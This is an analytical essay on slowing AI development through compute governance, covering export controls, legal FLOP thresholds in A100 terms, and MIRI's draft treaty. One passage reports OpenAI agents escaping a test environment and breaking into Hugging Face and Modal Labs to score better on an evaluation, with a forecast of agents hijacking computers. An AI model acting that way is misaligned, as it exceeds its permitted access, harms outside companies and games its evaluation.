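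The letter's signatories concede that nobody can recall a model once its weights are out, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models just as good. In a reply that Anthropic published three days later, Amodei accepts much of the letter but rejects this argument, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He seems right that the signatories generalise too far from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often send out a fix within days. But his objection applies only to models with dangerous abilities, which today are a small minority of open-weight models.

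### How scarcity makes allies

As long as good chips are scarce, any rule about them also determines who can build AI. This puts people with very different aims on the same side of the debate over controls.

Safety advocates want to restrict chips to slow AI progress and reduce the number of developers to watch, while China hawks want to keep the United States ahead. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, connects the two positions in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). It presents the argument that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast it is developed, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. Someone concerned about safety can therefore end up supporting the hawks' chip policy.

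Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He wants to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that this is an argument about the wrong state having AI, which may be good US policy but "is not a safety argument". That is true of the fear of Chinese military power, but Amodei also makes a safety argument when he says that fewer chips in China means fewer dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.

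China hawks and advocates of a worldwide pause agree only on export controls. Pause advocates have no reason to want anyone to win the AI race. The hawks want to keep chips from China so that American companies can win it, which gives them no reason to support a cap on American clusters.

Among opponents of controls, chip sellers have the clearest financial interest, since they lose every customer the government excludes. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, also made a strategic argument. According to Rhodium, he and others in the technology industry argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, while continued sales would keep it dependent on American ones. Part of this argument can be tested against Rhodium's projections, which compare American compute in 2030 with the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies and two assumptions about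 Chinese production.

| US policy | China expands chip production slowly | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-making, with Chinese firms renting chips through US cloud companies | 5 times China's | 3 times China's |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and no H200 sales to China | 17 times China's | 5 times China's |

If Huang was entirely right that strict controls cause Chinese production to take off and deals prevent it, the projected American lead in 2030 is about five times under either policy. If he was even partly wrong, strict controls give the United States a larger lead. The projections leave out any influence Washington might gain from China's dependence, which was the other half of his argument and is much harder to measure.

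Companies that already own large clusters have reasons both to support controls and to oppose them. Rules that require licences, audits and security teams cost a large company little and could keep newcomers out. But cloud companies also earn money when other firms rent chips to run open-weight models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own much of the world's AI compute, all signed the open-weights letter.

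### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Critics of AI controls have mainly accused Anthropic of this, which sells access to closed models and did not sign the open-weights letter. One critic quoted in The Next Web attributed the refusal to Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the names missing from the letter were far more interesting than the names on it.

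Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Reports had suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. He says such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, since it would not stop terrorists or foreign armies from using the models. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with start-ups and academics exempt if their models are less capable. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small clusters on the same principle.

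He has also said that a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An incumbent mainly interested in protection would instead ask for one lenient national rule and immunity for following it.

These replies don't fully answer the charge. The policies Amodei does support would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whose cheap or free models take business from it. Export controls deny them chips, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, would remove a cheaper way to catch up. Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. There is also a less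 sinister commercial explanation for wanting to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

How much suspicion a proposal deserves depends on what it would do. A permanent licence requirement for large clusters would favour whoever already has a licence, whereas a waiting period for the most advanced models would slow the leader most and give others time to catch up. A company's interest in a policy doesn't make the policy wrong, and the same applies to opponents such as Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models.

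### July 2026: the letters

The politics moved quickly in 2026, partly because governments had started to intervene and partly because of a security incident at OpenAI. Before July, Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation.

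OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. In a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Both sides of the open-weights dispute could cite the incident, because it made the danger of fast progress easier to believe in but involved closed models inside a leading laboratory. Hugging Face and Modal signed the open-weights letter.

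A different event prompted that letter. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its arrival set off the industry's campaign. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X.

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control, that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*.

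The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. An early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* has 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind (2%). Musk's company was absent. The letter shows that many senior people were worried, but not what most employees thought.

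Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he didn't know whether one would be necessary. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to this sort of caution. He complained that the letter's opening statement that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" was a mild way to describe a dispute over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and argued that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was justified because it let people with different views of the danger sign. The vague wording leaves much undecided, including whether the tools for pacing would involve control of chips.

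### September: Amodei, Altman, Musk and Trump

In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). About a week later Amodei published his first essay on the subject. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because the agents in the OpenAI incident had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic if more capable agents did the same. He thought that within six to twelve months such a group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

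His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify them.

The second step conflicts with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. The waiver is the part of the plan most open to the charge of capture, because companies allowed to agree on a pace for safety might also make agreements unrelated to safety.

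Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk agreed too, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Altman committed only to admitting the evaluators, so OpenAI could continue at any speed until someone arranged the rest of what Amodei had called for.

President Trump rejected the idea that Sunday. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He allowed that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. The same weekend, China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). A country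 with fewer advanced chips can gain influence by giving models away, without exporting many chips. Hsiao also notes that Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach.

Congress did no more than the president. Some House Democrats wanted to postpone a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but Congress passed none before the November elections.

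Polls had for years suggested that voters were more cautious than Washington. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published a YouGov survey in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9% put speed first. People can hold such opinions without caring much about them, and neither survey shows whether voters would support licences for chips or a cap on clusters. When Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Rhodium noted a growing backlash against building AI data centres, a separate grievance that could make large clusters harder to build whatever people think of the models.

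### Nvidia and Megaspeed

On 12 November Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and left its board. Fried, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Jensen out* that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, would run the company for the time being. Rhodium says the board asked him to resign after leaks connected him to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers.

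Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the office that administers export controls. The department also reportedly spent months putting off a decision to place Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign firm's access to American technology, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list. If the reports are accurate, this was regulatory capture in the opposite direction from the one Andreessen feared, because a company used its influence to keep controls weak.

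According to Rhodium, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI was part of the motive behind the leaks, and presented the resignation as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Huang's departure removed the best-known opponent of tighter chip controls, but Rhodium reports no evidence that safety advocates caused it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed Commerce's November rule on renting chips abroad, so any victory belonged at least as much to the China hawks.

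### November: a delay, and a dispute about pausing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from improving itself without limit, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He also wants to keep export controls, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills to tighten control of chips.

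Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

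The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones. The longest waiting period is the one Amodei proposes for the law.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
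|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, by contrast, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue during the delay. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. They are also based on stronger commitments than anyone has made. The estimate for the longer waiting period, for example, is for a policy that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

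Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay and Lifland is describing what everyone else gains. That difference makes slowing down alone very unattractive. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself.

Amodei and Lifland differ more deeply about how much time is needed. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. If so, the United States might be able to use part of its lead over China to proceed more cautiously, and export controls help by lengthening that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any lead America has, so only an agreement with China can provide the time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible,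 partly to persuade Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

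## Where the legal lines are drawn, measured in A100s

To slow AI development, a law or a treaty with China has to specify how much computing is too much. Drafters have set thresholds for the total FLOP of a training run, the peak FLOP/s of a cluster, and the number of chips at a site.

A threshold on total FLOP treats a thousand chips running for a year the same as twelve thousand running for a month, which makes sense because a model's capability depends on the total. But nobody can tell a run's total by looking at the building. An inspector can work out a cluster's peak speed before anyone uses it, but can't tell from that how long a run will last, or whether the cluster trains models at all. Counting chips is simplest, but a count goes out of date with every new generation, so drafters usually state the count in equivalents of a particular chip.

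### The rules and their status

The EU's AI Act has the lower of the two main training thresholds now in force. Under Article 51, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce dangers, including loss of control over the model. The European Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

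These rules have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the act to postpone other parts of it. The 10^25 threshold was still in force in September, when Ansari (2026) compared the existing regimes in *Beyond Training*.

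France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

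The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report larger training runs to the government. Companies also had to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second if the machines were in one data centre and joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Neither threshold limited what companies could do, and both lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation from the same month, also used 10^26. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

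California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes it as transparency legislation that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. The legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

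Two more thresholds apply to hardware. The November 2026 export rule on compute for Chinese companies applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, with thresholds for both training runs and sites.

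To convert a total into A100s, one has to assume a running time and a utilisation. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one A100 performs

312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Converting speed thresholds into A100s requires no such assumption, because the A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s and its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

| Rule | Threshold | Arithmetic | A100s | Status, December 2026 |
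|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: runs need approval | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 10 | Proposal |
| MIRI draft: ban on further training of old models | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 103 | Proposal |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 103 | In force |
| MIRI draft: ban on runs | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 1,030 | Proposal |
| EU: systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 10,300 | In force |
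| California SB 53: frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 103,000 | In force |
| Order 14110: runs to report | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 ÷ (9.7 × 10^20) | 103,000 | Revoked |
| Order 14110: clusters to report | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^20 ÷ (3.12 × 10^14) | 320,000 | Revoked |
| Export rule: compute for Chinese companies | 12,000,000 TPP | 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 | 2,400 | In force |
| MIRI draft: unmonitored site, by speed | 253,184 TPP | 253,184 ÷ 4,992 | 51 | Proposal |
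| MIRI draft: unmonitored site, by memory | 1,280 GB | 1,280 ÷ 80 | 16 | Proposal |

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. The 25,000 A100s used had ten times the computing power at which the export rule begins to apply, but a thirteenth of the level at which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a cluster. The 2,048 A100s that trained LLaMA-65B would fall just under the export threshold.

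The number of A100s needed to reach a legal threshold depends on how long the training run lasts. A developer could reach 10^25 FLOP in six months with about 5,200 A100s. Meta's Prometheus site would get there in about nine hours if all of it worked on one run at 40% utilisation. It would pass 10^26, a threshold that once marked an exceptional project, in under four days.

Order 14110's two thresholds also did not match closely. A company could have trained a reportable model in 90 days on a cluster a third of the reportable size. The cluster threshold also counted integer operations. The A100 does 8-bit integer arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit training arithmetic, so 160,000 chips would have met the threshold when measured by integer operations. TPP avoids this problem because it multiplies speed by bit length, which gives the A100 a score of 4,992 either way.

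### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft is much stricter than any existing law. It is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do it safely, which might take decades. It had at least one forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but specifies far more. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

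The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would have no oversight. LLaMA-65B, at 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would need permission, and GPT-4, at more than twenty times the limit, would be banned.

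The draft would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so a ban on using them would not work. The draft does limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. The coalition could make exceptions for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, and some of the exempted training runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

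MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* presents the 10^24 FLOP threshold as a guess. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so MIRI chose a number below the 2025 frontier, with some margin for better algorithms before the treaty took effect. A training run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025. MIRI calls the choice a gamble. The technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval.

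Under the draft, any group of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s would have to move to a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s match 51 A100s in speed, but the draft also caps a group's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, to make it harder to split a banned training run among small sites. Sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s have that much memory, so their owner would reach the limit at the same number of chips as an owner of H100s, with less than a third of the computing power. For the 40-gigabyte version, the limit would be 32 chips.

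MIRI chose 16 H100s largely because of how long a banned training run would take on them. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The A100 doesn't support this 8-bit format, and 51 A100s at the table's 40% utilisation would need five years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many.

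This reasoning fits the limit for old models much less well. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. An undeclared site could therefore take a powerful open-weight model and break the ban on further training in that time, without exceeding the limit on chips.

One objection is that a cap of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe, and 16 H100s using 16-bit numbers would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat one. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s, or about 200 A100s, would need roughly fifty years, so by this argument a cap of 64 looks safe enough.

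The objection is right if the goal is to prevent training runs at the 2025 frontier. But MIRI wants to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less, and on its own assumptions 64 H100s could do one in six months. Raising the cap on sites therefore makes sense only if the limit on runs is raised too. The low cap would, however, affect plenty of universities and companies that will never train anything like GPT-4. By the draft's example, three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed it, and many such organizations have a use for three servers. They would have to move their chips to a monitored facility, though they could still use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

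A cap of 16 may also be too low to enforce, because sites that small may be hard to find. MIRI thinks that finding sites with 10,000 chips is fairly easy, that 1,000 is uncertain, and that below 100 it may become quite difficult, and it admits that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the smallest site that satellites reliably detect at 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, over 600 times the cap. Under a treaty, sales records and informers could reveal many smaller sites, but a government that helped hide them would be hard to expose.

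**Limits on research.** Instead of the falling cap that Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, MIRI's draft tries to stop algorithms from improving. It restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise capability or cut the compute needed
- training across scattered sites, or methods designed to get round the FLOP limits
- advances in making AI chips
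- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities. To check compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps only hundreds critical to frontier work, which makes the task more manageable than it sounds.

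This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to carry out in the United States. Mark and Scher thought that, of all the elements of AI development, the First Amendment was most likely to protect training algorithms. The draft's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even privately. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to print an account of the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

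Still, MIRI has a strong reason to restrict research as well as compute. Without limits on research, the coalition would have to find ever smaller sites, so a compute cap alone could work for a while but not for decades.

### The dispute over FLOP as a measure of risk

MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. They can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts. The dispute is over how well FLOP predicts danger.

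Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 against using fixed compute thresholds to limit AI risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari summarises her as arguing that more training compute doesn't always make a model riskier, and that some of a model's capability comes from how people use it after training. MIRI also cites her on the technical ambiguities in counting FLOP.

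DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate that MIRI uses, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total. The EU's threshold therefore covers the original GPT-4 but not R1, even though R1 is much better at mathematics and programming.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds for a narrower purpose: regulators would use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then judge those models by other means. They agree that compute thresholds are insufficient alone, but consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds would be better, since a regulator can use both. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP total for better methods, and in combining compute with test results or a model's number of users. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 follows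 this pattern. Independent evaluators would test models above a compute threshold for four kinds of danger, and the government could block a release based on the results.

When a threshold is used as a filter, catching a harmless model does little damage, because the developer usually only has to run some tests. The bigger weakness is that nobody goes on to examine the models that fall below the threshold. Defending the threshold as a filter doesn't answer Hooker's criticism on this point.

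Article 51 gives the EU a partial remedy by letting the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk class whatever its FLOP total, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. DeepSeek-R1 could in principle have entered the class that way. But in February 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, an internal document included the criteria for such designations among the rules that the Commission had given lower priority.

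Hooker's objection that compute is a crude measure matters more for a ban, because a developer who crosses 10^24 FLOP under MIRI's treaty doesn't get a second, fairer test unless the coalition grants an exception. But the treaty's limits on research would make the measure less crude. Compute is a poor guide to capability mainly because data and algorithms keep changing, and if the treaty really froze them, a given number of FLOP would indicate roughly the same capability from one year to the next. It is doubtful that the treaty could do this, but anyone who accepts the research limits has much less reason to worry about Hooker's objection.

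### What reinforcement learning and heavy inference do to the count

In 2023 nearly all the compute for a language model went into predicting text. Developers now add long stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute in these stages goes into generating and scoring attempts. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token doesn't count this compute correctly, since a discarded attempt still takes about two operations per parameter per token.

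Whether computation after the first stage of training counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should include later stages and inference. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The EU allows developers to calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies that formula and includes the 32 chips that ran a judging model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. Another developer could plausibly leave those chips out and report a lower total for the same model.

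Developers can also start from somebody else's model. Under the EU's rules, whoever modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is about 3,400 A100s running for 90 days. For a model like GPT-4, a third of the actual training compute would be more than twice that. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so almost none of it will reach the threshold.

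This spares thousands of small companies from pointless paperwork. But it also means that the more powerful the original model is, the more additional training anyone can do before the duties apply, which seems backwards if the concern is dangerous capability. MIRI's limit is 10^23 FLOP regardless of the original model's size.

Inference creates a harder problem, because a developer can improve a model's answers without training it further, by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it makes up the difference with inference. That would reduce the training cluster from 103,000 A100s to about 1,000. None of the thresholds Ansari compares, from the EU, Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code, attaches any duty to inference.

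Extra inference can substitute for training only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that performance tends to plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. The paper still concludes that inference threatens the whole approach of training thresholds. Adding inference to the total wouldn't work well, because a model's legal status would then depend on what each user did with it. One possible fix the paper suggests is to keep 10^26 for training and add a lower threshold to catch systems that might otherwise escape.

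Thresholds on hardware work better here because a cluster has the same peak speed whether it trains a model or runs one. MIRI's cap on unmonitored sites would therefore also restrict heavy inference, as would the export rule's limit on what Chinese companies can rent. But inside MIRI's monitored facilities, owners could still run existing models on as many chips as they had. The draft allows this because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

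## Controlling who can buy or rent the chips

Most compute thresholds now in force require developers to report or test something. American export controls go further and, since 2022, have kept some buyers from getting the best chips at all. They are the only large test so far of control through hardware. Their aim is narrower than that of safety campaigners, because the US government wants to hold back China and has never tried to slow American companies this way.

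### The 2022 rule and the A800

In late August 2022 Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the US government had restricted exports of their best data-centre chips, including the A100. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a general rule. The bureau justified it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by citing China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

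The rule covered chips that could both transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The A100 was only just covered, since it transfers exactly 600 gigabytes and performs 624 trillion such operations per second. Exporters could apply for a licence, but the bureau would start from a presumption of denial.

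TSMC makes the A100 in Taiwan, so an ordinary ban on shipments from the United States would have missed much of the trade. The bureau therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Another part of the 2022 rule was meant to stop China from replacing the chips it could no longer buy. It restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans without a licence from helping China make advanced chips.

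The export controls put about $400 million of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter at risk, and within weeks Nvidia had a substitute for China on sale. The A800 was an A100 with its links to other chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) quotes Nvidia as saying that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

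Limiting the links between chips makes some sense, because it restricts clusters while sparing chips that work alone. An analyst quoted by Reuters called the A800 a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. But the A800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100, and engineers can arrange a training run so that less data crosses the links. A Chinese company that bought 25,000 A800s would have had a cluster like GPT-4's, and the slower links probably wouldn't have held it back severely.

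### The 2023 revision and the H20

Nvidia did the same to the A100's successor, the H100, and sold it in China as the H800. Fortune (2023) reported that the Biden administration moved to stop these sales in October 2023. The bureau dropped the limit on links and measured chips by total processing performance (TPP) and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

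A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more. Below that, the rules also considered density. Export Compliance Daily describes the lower tier as chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The density test stops a manufacturer from selling a fast chip as several slow ones that a buyer then joins together. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so it needed a licence too.

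Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the new limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both limits that applied to it.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | TPP | Links, gigabytes per second | Worth in A100s | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 1 | Restricted since August 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 1 | Allowed until October 2023 |
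| H800 | 990 | 15,840 | 400 | 3.2 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 0.5 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 900 | 3.2 | Case by case since January 2026 |

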